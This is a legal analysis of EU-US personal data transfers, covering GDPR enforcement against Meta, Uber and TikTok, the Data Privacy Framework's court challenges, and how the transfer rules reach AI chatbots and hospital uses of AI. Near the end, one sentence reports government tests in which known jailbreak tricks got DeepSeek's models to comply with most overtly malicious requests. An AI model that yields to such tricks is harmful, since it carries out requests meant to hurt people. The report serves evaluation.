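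The final decision, of 12 May 2023, therefore contained three measures:

- a fine of €1.2 billion, the largest under the GDPR;
- an order to suspend future transfers to the United States within five months;
- an order to end, within six months, the unlawful processing in the United States of data Meta had already transferred, including its storage there. EPIC's *Ireland Fines Meta €1.2 Billion, Orders Halt of Personal Data Transfers* (2023) understood this as an order to delete the data.

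All this concerned Facebook and not Instagram or WhatsApp, which send data to the United States too.

Schrems complained on 25 June 2013, almost ten years before the order. Kowalski and Burke (2023), in *Data transfers and enforcement*, call the dispute "the privacy world's longest running battle". The regulator's initial refusal to investigate and the litigation over that refusal took up the first two years and three months. The argument about contractual clauses lasted from the end of 2015 to July 2020. After the Court ruled on Facebook's own case and found American law inadequate, the regulator took another two years and ten months to reach an order.

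According to The Register's *That Meta GDPR fine is €1.2B* (2023), Meta was counting on the Data Privacy Framework to take effect before it had to stop its transfers. Brussels and Washington had agreed on the outline in March 2022, and the US president had signed the necessary executive order that October. The Commission adopted the new adequacy decision on 10 July 2023, three months before the deadline. Meta certified under it, which gave the transfers a new legal basis. Its European users lost no services, although the fine remained and Meta appealed.

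This leaves open what Meta would have done if the negotiations had failed. The five-month period gave Meta time to comply and politicians time to finish negotiating. Nobody has shown that the regulators chose it to help the negotiations, but the adequacy decision was already in draft when they set it.

### Uber: a fine without an order

The Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million in August 2024 for sending drivers' data to its American parent company for over two years without a transfer tool. The data included location records, photographs, identity documents, payment details and, in some cases, criminal and medical records. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation, and the case went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

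Uber had removed the standard contractual clauses from its agreements in August 2021 because the Commission had indicated that the new clauses were not designed for recipients themselves subject to the GDPR, as Uber's American company was. The regulator answered that Uber still needed a valid basis for the transfers. Uber called the fine unjustified and said it would challenge it.

The regulator had no unlawful transfers left to suspend, because Uber had ended the breach by joining the Data Privacy Framework at the end of 2023. Uber's app worked throughout. The case was also rather different from Meta's, because Uber's breach was the lack of a safeguard, so the regulator did not need to decide whether any safeguard could have protected the data from the NSA.

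### TikTok: an order without effect

China has no adequacy decision and no prospect of one, so the Commission could not rescue TikTok as it had rescued Meta. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry on 14 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok application to stay data transfer suspension*, and announced its decision on 2 May 2025. TikTok kept European users' data outside China, but staff in China could open it remotely, which counts as a transfer. TikTok had not shown that the data received essentially equivalent protection there, or told users that China was a destination. The regulator fined it €530 million in total and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it brought its processing into compliance within six months.

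McCurry's *TikTok fined €530 million by Ireland’s watchdog* reports that TikTok denied throughout the inquiry that it stored Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025, shortly before the decision, it admitted to the regulator that a limited amount had been stored there. This led to a second inquiry in July 2025, which, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, included an inspection of TikTok's offices.

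The suspension order has since gone through three Irish court rulings on whether to pause it and one on whether it was lawful:

- On 5 June 2025 a High Court judge paused the order, which would have applied from 29 November, until a fuller hearing in October, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025).
- On 13 November 2025 the High Court extended the pause until it had decided TikTok's appeal.
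- On 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the regulator's attempt to end the pause.
- On 3 June 2026 the High Court decided the main appeal. It upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the suspension order and the accompanying compliance order, and told the regulator to think again.

In *2025 IEHC 619* (2025), the High Court considered whether to pause the order against TikTok. TikTok claimed that complying would cost it billions of euros that it could not recover if it later won. The regulator answered that the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. The judge found that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok was almost impossible to quantify, and the Supreme Court agreed, as RTÉ reported. A large service will nearly always be able to make the same argument, because the cost of rebuilding its systems grows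 with its size. However, the Supreme Court did require a company asking for a pause to have a strong case, according to Matheson's *Raising the Bar*.

The June judgment removed the order against TikTok, but the company lost its argument about what a data exporter must show. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that TikTok had argued that an exporter only had to satisfy itself that the data was safe. Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy held that the exporter must also be able to demonstrate it. A regulator can therefore find a breach if the exporter's assessment has a serious gap, without carrying out its own study of Chinese law. This makes it considerably easier to find against a company that sends data to a country whose surveillance laws are obscure.

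The orders were overturned because the regulator made two mistakes in reaching them. It refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it concluded without explanation that Project Clover, TikTok's programme of extra privacy measures, did not justify a milder response. Neither mistake affected the finding of a breach, and the regulator could in principle correct both and issue the same orders again.

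The regulator can therefore still lawfully order TikTok to stop sending the data to China, but no order currently requires it to stop. At the end of June 2026, the regulator said it would decide on new measures "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026), and no replacement order appears to have followed. In July 2026, almost five years after the inquiry began, TikTok could still send the data to China.

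The €530 million fine is also unsettled. According to McCann FitzGerald, the court upheld the regulator's right to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment. Some press reports were less exact. For example, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the court had left the fine standing. The judge gave a separate ruling on the fines on 30 June, and two weeks later Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, reported that the EU's top court would give guidance before the Irish court decides. TikTok does not have to pay in the meantime, because under Irish law an appeal automatically suspends a fine (Irish Legal News, *High Court*). An appeal does not automatically suspend an order to stop transfers, so TikTok had to ask for a pause.

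### Who did lose a service

The clearest loss of service was in Denmark. In July 2022 the country's regulator banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Chromebook laptops and Google Workspace in its schools, partly because the municipality had not assessed the risks properly and partly because data might reach the United States. Pupils began the school year in August without the laptops. In September the regulator suspended the ban so that the municipality could put its contracts and paperwork in order. The ban applied only to Helsingør, and anyone else in Denmark could keep using the same products.

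Much larger withdrawals have happened without any order. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and many other American newspapers blocked European readers instead of adapting their websites. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, counted more than 1,000 American news sites still unavailable in Europe that August. Those publishers earned little from their few European readers. Meta, which earned roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, had far more reason to stay and negotiate.

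### What compliance cost

Most of the published estimates come from organisations with a stake in the matter. In late 2020, DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include the large American technology companies, worked with other business associations to survey almost 300 companies. Of these, 85% used standard contractual clauses, and most of those that did had their headquarters in Europe. These results are plausible and fit the earlier figures, but companies that depend on transfers were probably the most likely to respond.

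In 2021 DIGITALEUROPE also commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the wider effects. Frontier calculated that the EU could lose €1.3 trillion in output by 2030 if data transfers became much harder. This scenario assumed that companies would largely lose the ability to use contractual clauses, but they can still use them.

The most detailed figures for small firms come from Britain. *The Cost of Data Inadequacy* (2020), by University College London's European Institute and the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, estimated what British firms would spend if the Commission did not approve the United Kingdom's data protection after Brexit. Firms receiving European data would then have needed contractual clauses, as American ones did after the two rulings. The study put the average cost at £3,000 for a business with fewer than ten employees, £10,000 for a small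 one, about £20,000 for a medium-sized one and about £163,000 for a large one, and the total at £1 billion to £1.6 billion. It relied largely on interviews with lawyers, data protection officers and business representatives. The Commission approved the UK in June 2021, so nobody could check the forecast against actual spending.

These figures also predate the stricter interpretation of the clauses. They mostly cover finding the transfers and signing the contracts, while a proper assessment of a foreign country's surveillance law can cost much more. A bank can commission one from a law firm, but a shop with five employees will generally accept whatever its software supplier has written and has little chance of negotiating better terms with Google or Microsoft.

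In a 2023 working paper for the European University Institute, Ferracane and colleagues estimated that adequacy decisions raise digital trade between the countries they connect by between 6% and 14%. That gives some idea of what companies lose when a decision ends, though the estimate averages over many countries and does not isolate the two periods when the United States had no adequacy decision. No independent study appears to have measured what firms spent before and after either ruling.

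## Could the Data Privacy Framework fall too?

A case already before the Court of Justice might bring the framework down. A lower EU court upheld the framework in September 2025, but it considered American law only as it stood in July 2023. Since then, President Donald Trump has dismissed three members of the board that oversees the surveillance safeguards, and the US Supreme Court has ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of the agency that polices participating companies. The framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

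### What the United States changed in 2022

The 2020 ruling found that Europeans could not enforce any limits on US surveillance powers, and that the Privacy Shield ombudsperson was neither independent nor able to bind the intelligence agencies. President Joe Biden addressed both problems on 7 October 2022 by signing Executive Order 14086, and the attorney general issued an accompanying regulation. The Commission relied on both documents when it adopted the new adequacy decision on 10 July 2023. The duties of participating companies changed much less, as Nash points out.

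The order allows agencies to collect communications only where necessary for an approved intelligence priority and in proportion to it. It lists the aims that can justify surveillance, such as countering terrorism, and rules out others, such as suppressing dissent. Agencies may still collect in bulk, but only when targeted collection could not reasonably achieve the aim. The limits cover both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, which the Court had objected to.

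To replace the ombudsperson, the order and the regulation created a complaints procedure in two stages:

1. A European complains to the data protection authority at home, without having to show that any agency holds their data. The authority forwards the complaint to Washington.
2. The civil liberties officer of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order the agencies to correct a violation.
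3. The complainant can then ask the new Data Protection Review Court to look at the case again. Three judges decide, and a lawyer with access to the secret material argues for the complainant's interests. Their decision binds the agencies.
4. The complainant receives a standard reply that does not reveal whether there was any surveillance.

Despite its name, the review court belongs to the Justice Department. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the government did not use the ordinary federal courts because those courts' rule on standing would have kept many Europeans out. The attorney general chooses the review court's judges from outside the government for fixed, renewable terms, and may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

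Congress took no part in these changes, and Section 702 still let agencies choose individual targets without a judge's approval. The regulation also requires the review court to interpret the order under American law alone, so the court may read "necessary" and "proportionate" to permit more surveillance than the EU Court of Justice would.

### The four arguments in Latombe v Commission

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sits on the board of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, but he sued as a private citizen. On 6 September 2023 he asked the General Court to annul the adequacy decision, according to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble?* (2025). By going straight to that court, he avoided the years Schrems had spent with the Irish regulator and courts, but he had to show that the decision affected him directly. The judges left that question open and rejected all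 his arguments on 3 September 2025.

Latombe mainly argued that the review court is not an independent tribunal. Its judges review the decisions of an official in the intelligence director's office. The attorney general appoints the judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog that is part of the executive. The attorney general is barred from supervising them day to day, but Latombe thought this left room for other kinds of supervision.

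According to a summary published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court considered the official's own position irrelevant, since the review court exists to correct that official's decisions. The judges accepted that the board had an independent membership even though it sat within the executive. They also relied on the fact that only the attorney general can dismiss a review court judge, and only for a valid reason, and that the order bans improper influence by the attorney general or the agencies. They noted that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or repeal its decision if that law changes. This last point leaves the risk with the Commission, which kept Safe Harbor in place for almost two years after reporting its defects, and does not show that the review court is independent.

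The EU's Charter also requires a tribunal to be "established by law", and Latombe objected that an attorney general had created this one. The General Court held that the guarantees of independence mattered more than the type of document that contained them. This had some support in a 2020 ruling, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a body other than an ordinary court could provide the remedy if its guarantees were essentially equivalent to those the Charter requires. The General Court concluded that the United States had fixed the defects identified in that ruling.

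Latombe's second argument was that agencies should need permission from a judge or other independent authority before they collect Europeans' data in bulk. The General Court replied that the 2020 ruling required only judicial review afterwards, which the new review court could provide. It found the order's conditions for bulk collection clear enough. It rejected the comparison with the Court of Justice's data retention rulings in the *La Quadrature du Net* litigation, saying those cases concerned a different situation.

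Latombe also relied on *Big Brother Watch*, the 2021 Strasbourg judgment on British bulk interception, and the General Court's reasoning looks weakest in its reply to this argument. The Strasbourg court had listed independent authorisation among the safeguards a state needs, and wanted it given before any collection, when the state defines an operation's object and scope. The General Court answered that authorisation was only one safeguard among several, and that the first stage of interception intrudes less on private life than later ones. It pointed instead to inspectors general, congressional committees, the oversight board and the review court. But the review court acts only on individual complaints, and few people will complain about surveillance they don't know about.

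The third argument, about commercial uses of data, was that the United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. According to Nash, the General Court rejected this argument for three reasons. First, the GDPR often continues to apply to the company that handles the transferred data. Second, American laws on credit, housing, employment and insurance already restrict automated decisions in the areas where they do most harm. Third, the cases that fall outside both sets of rules are too few to make American protection inadequate as a whole.

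The fourth argument was that the framework demanded less data security than Article 32 of the GDPR. The judges rejected this argument because they found that the two texts imposed similar duties in different words.

Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, thinks that the General Court was less demanding than the Court of Justice and drew mainly on the more lenient Strasbourg case law. That criticism seems fair. Allioui's objection that the judges weakened the test from "essentially" to "substantially" equivalent does not hold up, because, as a reader pointed out below the article, the French version of the 2015 ruling already used *substantiellement* and the English version of *Latombe* keeps "essentially".

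### Why the General Court judged the law of 2023

In a direct action for annulment, the court reviews whether a decision was lawful when the institution adopted it. The General Court therefore confirmed only that American protection was adequate "on the date of adoption", according to the press release reprinted in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Trump had been back in office for more than seven months when the court ruled, but nothing he had done in that time counted in its assessment.

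Allioui calls this a departure from earlier rulings, since the Court of Justice said in 2015 that it would take account of events after the Commission's decision. Nash's explanation is more convincing. The 2015 and 2020 cases came from a national court, which asked whether a Commission decision was valid at the time of the dispute, whereas Latombe challenged the new decision directly, soon after its adoption.

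No EU court has yet examined how the review court works in practice, or whether agencies apply the new limits as the Commission expected. Nor has any considered the April 2024 amendment, in which Congress widened the range of companies that must assist with Section 702 surveillance. In noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems called Latombe's case "a rather narrow challenge" and said that a broader review should end differently.

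### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. He wants it to annul the adequacy decision itself or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court. He no longer contests the findings on automated decisions and security. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, distorted the evidence and gave insufficient reasons.
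- It was wrong to treat the form of the document that created the review court as unimportant, because a tribunal must be established by law.
- It made three errors about prior authorisation of bulk collection. Latombe says that it misread the 2020 ruling, wrongly set aside the *La Quadrature du Net* rulings of 2020 and 2024, and drew the wrong conclusion from *Big Brother Watch*.
- It contradicted itself about the president's power to update the list of permitted purposes for bulk collection, which the president can do in secret. Latombe relies here on a 2015 Strasbourg judgment against Russia.

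The first two grounds are the most dangerous for the Commission, because the Court of Justice has already rejected an American official, the ombudsperson, for being too close to the government. The review court's judges are better protected than the ombudsperson was, and their decisions are binding. But a member of the president's cabinet still appoints them, under rules that the executive branch wrote.

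None of the four grounds of appeal disputes the General Court's decision to assess American law as it stood in 2023. An appeal is also limited to points of law, so the Court of Justice will probably not rule on what has happened in Washington since then. It might not consider the grounds at all, because it could decide that Latombe had no right to sue.

Ireland and the United States are parties to the appeal alongside the Commission. *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal* (Newman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court also let Microsoft submit its own arguments in support of the Commission, after the company argued that a ruling against the framework would change its legal position. On 19 November 2026 Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

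### What has changed in Washington since 2023

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board advises the attorney general on appointing the review court's judges and checks how the complaints procedure works. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes that the General Court counted the board's independence in the framework's favour. Latombe had not disputed that the board reviews the agencies' work.

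The dismissals left the board without the three members it needs to take formal decisions. Lewis Silkin wrote in September 2025 that it had a quorum again, but Nash wrote two months later that it did not. The disagreement may come from the lawsuits, since a federal judge reinstated two of the members in May 2025 and an appeals court suspended that ruling a few weeks later. The review court can hear complaints without the board, but then nobody outside the intelligence agencies and Congress regularly checks whether the agencies obey the court's decisions.

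Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but existing court approvals allow the surveillance to continue into March 2027. The House of Representatives had rejected an unchanged 18-month extension and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), and Congress passed only a stopgap in April. Members of both parties then blocked another temporary extension, Tucker (2026) reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*.

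American companies have strong reasons to keep cooperating in the meantime. They risk a fine of $250,000 a day if they refuse, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told NPR that the surveillance court has 30 days to settle any challenge and would probably compel them to cooperate quickly. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that, as of mid-July, Congress showed little urgency to revive the law.

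The lapse threatens the framework less than the dismissals do, because it removes a surveillance power and leaves the safeguards in place. If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will lose the power to compel companies, which the Court criticised in 2020. They might then rely more on Executive Order 12333. Nash worries that they could use the order to get round the framework, especially while the oversight board is weak. The 2022 limits also apply to collection under the order, so the main danger is poor supervision.

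### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal, without stated cause, of Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the framework against most participating companies, because a company that certifies and then breaks its promises is deceiving consumers. In 1935 the Court had upheld a law that protected the five commissioners from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court has now overruled that decision, holding that the FTC exercises executive power, which the president must control.

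The adequacy decision had expressly relied on the protection that the Supreme Court struck down. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision. The group argues that the EU treaties require an independent authority to supervise data protection, so a country without one cannot offer essentially equivalent protection. Its letter to the Commission the next day, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), adds that no other American body could take over the FTC's role. The Transportation Department supervises some companies, but the president controls it too, and private dispute bodies have no general enforcement power.

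noyb also applied the ruling to the Data Protection Review Court. If Congress cannot create an independent executive body, it argued, a president cannot create one by decree either. In its view the conflict will last until the EU changes its treaties, which needs every member state's agreement, or the United States changes or reinterprets its constitution. It therefore asked the Commission to repeal the adequacy decision in an orderly way, with transition periods, to avoid the "compliance cliff" that companies faced in 2015 and 2020.

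The European Data Protection Board was more cautious. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (Talus, 2026), the Board's chair reminded the Commission that an independent supervisory authority is one of the key elements it must consider under the GDPR. She asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. She did not call for repeal or mention the review court.

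Officials from both governments responded in November at a privacy conference that Duball covered. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no practical impact. He said that the commissioners can still enforce the law and that few complaints reach them, because complainants go first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and then to arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the assessment was continuing. She said the ruling was mainly relevant to the framework's commercial side and did not affect other legal routes for transfers.

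noyb's reading is hard to defend when applied to the review court. Christakis and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court limited what Congress may impose on a president, whereas the review court's independence comes from rules the executive imposed on itself. American courts have held since the 1950s that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The Supreme Court also expressly left open whether judges outside the ordinary federal courts may be protected from dismissal, and it did not overrule the cases that allow such protection for lower-ranking officials.

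But this defence makes the judges' independence depend on an order and a regulation that the executive can withdraw. noyb has objected to this since 2022. Christakis and colleagues answer that the attorney general could repeal the regulation only through a public procedure with stated reasons. But the president can revoke the order much more easily.

On the FTC, noyb has the stronger case. Greenstein's reply addressed whether the FTC will keep enforcing the rules, but the test under the EU treaties is whether it is independent. The Court of Justice has been strict about independence within Europe, ruling in 2014 that Hungary had broken EU law merely by ending its data protection commissioner's term early. A foreign regulator need not match a European one in every detail, so the Commission could argue that the remaining safeguards are enough. It would still have to explain why a feature it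 cited as evidence in 2023 no longer matters. Christakis and colleagues call this question important and difficult but take no position on it.

The consequences of a ruling would depend on Klingvall's distinction. In 2015 and 2020 the Court objected to government surveillance, which affects data however a company transfers it. A ruling that concerned only the FTC would remove the adequacy decision but leave the surveillance safeguards in place. Europeans could also still use the complaints procedure, because their access to it comes from a separate designation by the US attorney general. Companies could therefore keep transferring data under standard contractual clauses with much less doubt than they had after 2020.

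### Who could end the framework, and how quickly

The Court of Justice, the European Commission and the US president could each bring the framework down, with very different amounts of warning:

- **The Court of Justice, in the Latombe appeal.** The two earlier cases took 15 and 26 months to go through the Court. At that pace a ruling would come in 2027. An annulment would probably take effect at once, as in 2015 and 2020. If an Advocate General gives an opinion first, companies will have some warning, but in 2015 that was only 13 days.
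- **The Court of Justice, in a new case by Schrems.** He announced one in July 2026, as Rath (2026) reported in *Datentransfers in die USA*, and said in August that his lawyers were drafting it. He had not filed it by 19 November. The deadline for a direct action passed in 2023, so he will have to start with a national regulator or court. Judging by his two earlier complaints, a case filed in early 2027 is unlikely to end before 2029, but the judges could consider everything that has happened since 2023.
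- **The Commission.** It would have to consult the member states first, except in an urgent case. A repeal does not apply retroactively, and the Commission could set a date months ahead to let companies prepare. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) thinks repeal unlikely, since the Commission has repeatedly approved the United States over the objections of regulators and the Court. The November statements support that view.
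- **The US president.** Trump could revoke Executive Order 14086 in a day and without notice. He revoked more than 80 orders on the first day of his second term. Nash thinks he would leave this one alone unless he wanted to end the arrangement, because American companies would bear much of the cost.

The framework would legally remain in force if the 2022 executive order were revoked. The adequacy decision would bind European regulators until the Commission repealed it or the Court annulled it, so data could lawfully flow for a while without the safeguards that justified the decision. Revocation would also harm companies outside the framework. Exporters using standard contractual clauses have relied on the same order since 2022 to assess American surveillance law, and they would have to suspend their transfers if they could no longer show that the data was safe.

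## Would such a ruling reach a foreign AI service?

Annulling the Data Privacy Framework would affect a foreign AI service only if using the service involves a transfer. That depends more on who passes the data to whom than on where the computers are. A hospital that sends a patient's records to an American AI company makes a transfer, but a patient who types the same details into that company's chatbot may not be making one.

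### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers without defining them, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supplied a definition. It uses two terms from the GDPR. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer has to meet three conditions:

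1. The sender is a controller or processor, and the GDPR applies to what it is doing with the data.
2. The sender passes the data to another controller or processor, or makes it available to one, for instance through remote access.
3. The recipient is in a country outside the EU, whether or not the GDPR applies to it too.

Under the second condition, data that someone enters about herself on a website has no sender in the legal sense, because she is neither a controller nor a processor. The Board gives the example of a woman in Rome who orders a dress from a foreign online shop with no presence in the EU. Her name and address go abroad, but no transfer takes place. There is also no transfer when a Polish company's employee opens its files on a business trip abroad, because the data stays within one company. Two companies in the same group, however, count as separate.

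The shop still has to obey the GDPR, because Article 3(2) applies it to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The shop therefore needs a legal basis for using customers' data, and it has to tell them what it does with the data and keep it secure. According to the EDPB, it must also consider the risk of excessive government access in its own country, and may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully process the data there. American surveillance law could therefore count against a company that makes no transfer, but a regulator would have to make that case company by company.

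The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation, and courts need not follow them. When the Board wrote them, it found little case law on what counts as a transfer.

### The argument over DeepSeek

The definition mattered in 2025, when European regulators investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had become popular that January. DeepSeek had no office in the EU and stored users' chats in China. In June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1), which requires safeguards for transfers, and asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany.

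Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the regulator chose the wrong rule. He argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a user's words go straight to DeepSeek's servers in China, with no European company in between, so the transfer rules do not apply, as with the dress shop. In *DeepSeek One Year Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) prefer the approach of Italy's regulator, which relied on Article 32, the duty to keep data secure.

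The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection does not seem to have answered him directly, but it repeated its claim in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. It wrote that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese processors, which it did not name. This resembles another of the Board's examples, in which the foreign dress shop hires a contractor outside the EU to process its orders. The customer does not make a transfer by placing an order, but the shop does by passing it to the contractor, even though neither company is in the EU.

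There is some evidence for Berlin's version. In South Korea, according to Christakis, DeepSeek blocked transfers to a separate company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, after the regulator intervened. DeepSeek's privacy policy for Europeans also describes the flow as possibly "a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer". Christakis seems right about the main flow, and Berlin about any data DeepSeek passes to other companies. But Berlin's argument would achieve little by itself, because DeepSeek could comply by doing its contractors' work in-house, and the chats would still end up in China.

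Winning the argument about transfers would not necessarily help DeepSeek either. Without a transfer, a regulator has little use for a suspension order and may go straight to a ban on processing, as Italy did. The fine could be smaller, though, because a breach of the security duty carries a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, half the limit for an unlawful transfer.

### One hospital letter, five set-ups

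Suppose Anna, a patient in Vienna, wants an American AI model to explain her hospital discharge letter in plain German. She pastes the letter into a chatbot herself in the first two set-ups below, and the hospital does it for her in the other three. Any transfer initially relies on the Data Privacy Framework.

| Set-up | Is there a transfer? | Who is responsible? | What changes on the day of annulment? |
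|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Anna uses a chatbot whose maker has no EU office | Not when she types, but yes if the maker passes the letter to another company outside the EU | The maker | Nothing for Anna's own typing. The maker needs a new legal basis for passing the letter on |
| (b) Anna has a contract with the maker's Irish subsidiary, which sends the letter to its US parent | Yes | The subsidiary | The subsidiary needs another legal basis at once |
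| (c) The hospital sends the letter to a US model over the internet | Yes | The hospital, with the AI company as its processor | The hospital needs another legal basis at once |
| (d) The hospital uses the same model on EU servers run by a US company's European subsidiary | No, if nobody outside the EU has access | The hospital, with the subsidiary as its processor | Nothing directly, but the hospital should reassess the risk |
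| (e) The hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines | No | The hospital | Nothing |

In set-up (a), the chatbot's maker might rent its computers from a cloud company. Because the GDPR applies to the maker, passing Anna's letter to the cloud company is a transfer, even if both firms are in San Francisco. After the annulment, the maker would need contractual clauses with the cloud company. Any European regulator could pursue the maker, since the maker has no lead authority, but would have trouble checking its contracts or collecting a fine.

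Set-up (b) is essentially the Facebook case, except that Anna's phone may send her letter directly to a server in the United States, bypassing the Irish company. Uber argued in the Netherlands that sending data this way was not a transfer. Its drivers had contracts with its Dutch company, but their data went from the app straight to the American parent, as Data Protection Report explains in *Lessons on international transfers to the US to organisations caught by the GDPR* (2024). The Dutch regulator decided that the Dutch company was the exporter, because it had considerable influence over the drivers and its staff helped them with tasks such as taking profile pictures.

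The EU's General Court reasoned similarly in January 2025. When a German man clicked "Sign in with Facebook" on a European Commission website, his browser sent his IP address to Meta. The court held the Commission responsible for the transfer because its link had created the conditions for it, and awarded him €400. An AI company with an Irish subsidiary therefore probably can't argue that its users export their own data.

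The Article 49 exception for transfers necessary to perform a contract is unlikely to help a foreign AI service either. Uber tried to rely on it, but the Dutch regulator replied that its transfers were "systematic, repetitive, and continuous", according to the Library of Congress in *Netherlands* (2024). Transfers of chatbot conversations are similarly regular.

The subsidiary would most likely turn to standard contractual clauses, as Facebook did after 2015. Its parent may itself fall under the GDPR, which was Uber's reason for dropping the clauses. But the lawyers at Data Protection Report think the clauses are still probably the best available solution.

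The rules thus give a company a reason to stay out of Europe. If it opens an Irish subsidiary to serve European users, their chats fall under the transfer rules, which it could largely avoid by serving them from California. Large companies still tend to set up in Europe, partly because a base there gives them a single lead regulator.

In set-up (c), the hospital remains responsible even if it has a contract with the AI company's Irish subsidiary, which makes the transfer when it forwards the letter to America. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection. The hospital's national regulator can order it to stop without consulting other European regulators about an American company. Public bodies such as Portugal's statistics institute and the Danish schools have already had to act much faster than Facebook did.

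The hospital could pseudonymise the letter before sending it. That may be enough for a letter about a broken wrist, but a rare disease could identify Anna even without her name.

Set-up (d) depends on details that a hospital may find hard to check. In the Board's version, a European subsidiary handles the data only in the EU, and not even its foreign parent has access. If an engineer in Seattle opens the letter to fix a fault, that is a transfer. There is probably also a transfer if the hospital signs its contract with the American parent instead of the subsidiary, even if the servers are in Frankfurt, because the third condition concerns where the recipient is.

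German judges have considered a very similar case, in which two hospital companies were buying software to manage patient discharge. One bidder planned to use the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company, with servers in Germany. In July 2022 a procurement tribunal ruled that the mere possibility of access from the United States was an unlawful transfer. The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe overturned the ruling two months later. It held that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's promise to keep the data in Germany unless they had specific reasons to doubt it.

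In set-up (e), no supplier can lose its legal basis, and no foreign government can order a supplier to hand over Anna's letter, whether the model is Chinese or American. But the hospital has to buy and maintain the hardware, and it becomes responsible for the model's weaknesses. Christakis cites US government tests of locally run models, carried out in October 2025. When testers used 17 known tricks to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 5% to 12%.

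### What the providers' terms provide

The largest American providers use set-up (b) for consumers. OpenAI adopted it on 15 February 2024, when its Irish subsidiary took over providing ChatGPT to Europeans, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. ConductAtlas' *EEA Switzerland Controller Identification*, an archived copy of the terms, shows that OpenAI Ireland Limited was still the controller in July 2026. Anthropic also uses an Irish subsidiary this way, according to ConductAtlas' *EEA data controller is Anthropic Ireland Limited*. Google uses Google Ireland Limited.

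Business customers, such as the hospital, are usually controllers and hire the AI company as a processor. OpenAI offers them an agreement that includes the standard contractual clauses, according to ConductAtlas' *GDPR Data Processing Agreement and Standard Contractual Clauses*, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* also provides for the clauses. Google has joined the Data Privacy Framework, and its cloud contracts fall back on the clauses if it needs another legal basis. So after an annulment, these customers should still have a valid contract but, like Facebook in July 2020, would face doubts about whether it could protect their data from American agencies.

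DeepSeek collects and stores users' data directly in China. It appointed a representative in Vienna in May 2025, after Greece's regulator intervened, but a representative is only a contact point and does not give the company a lead regulator. According to Christakis, DeepSeek has not offered Europeans any way to keep their data in Europe.

### Where the data is stored and where the model runs

Some providers let customers choose European "data residency", which can refer to where data is processed or where it is stored. When Anna's letter reaches an AI service, a computer that holds the model processes the text and writes an answer. The provider may then store a copy of the conversation somewhere else. A promise to store data in Europe therefore doesn't guarantee that the processing happens there.

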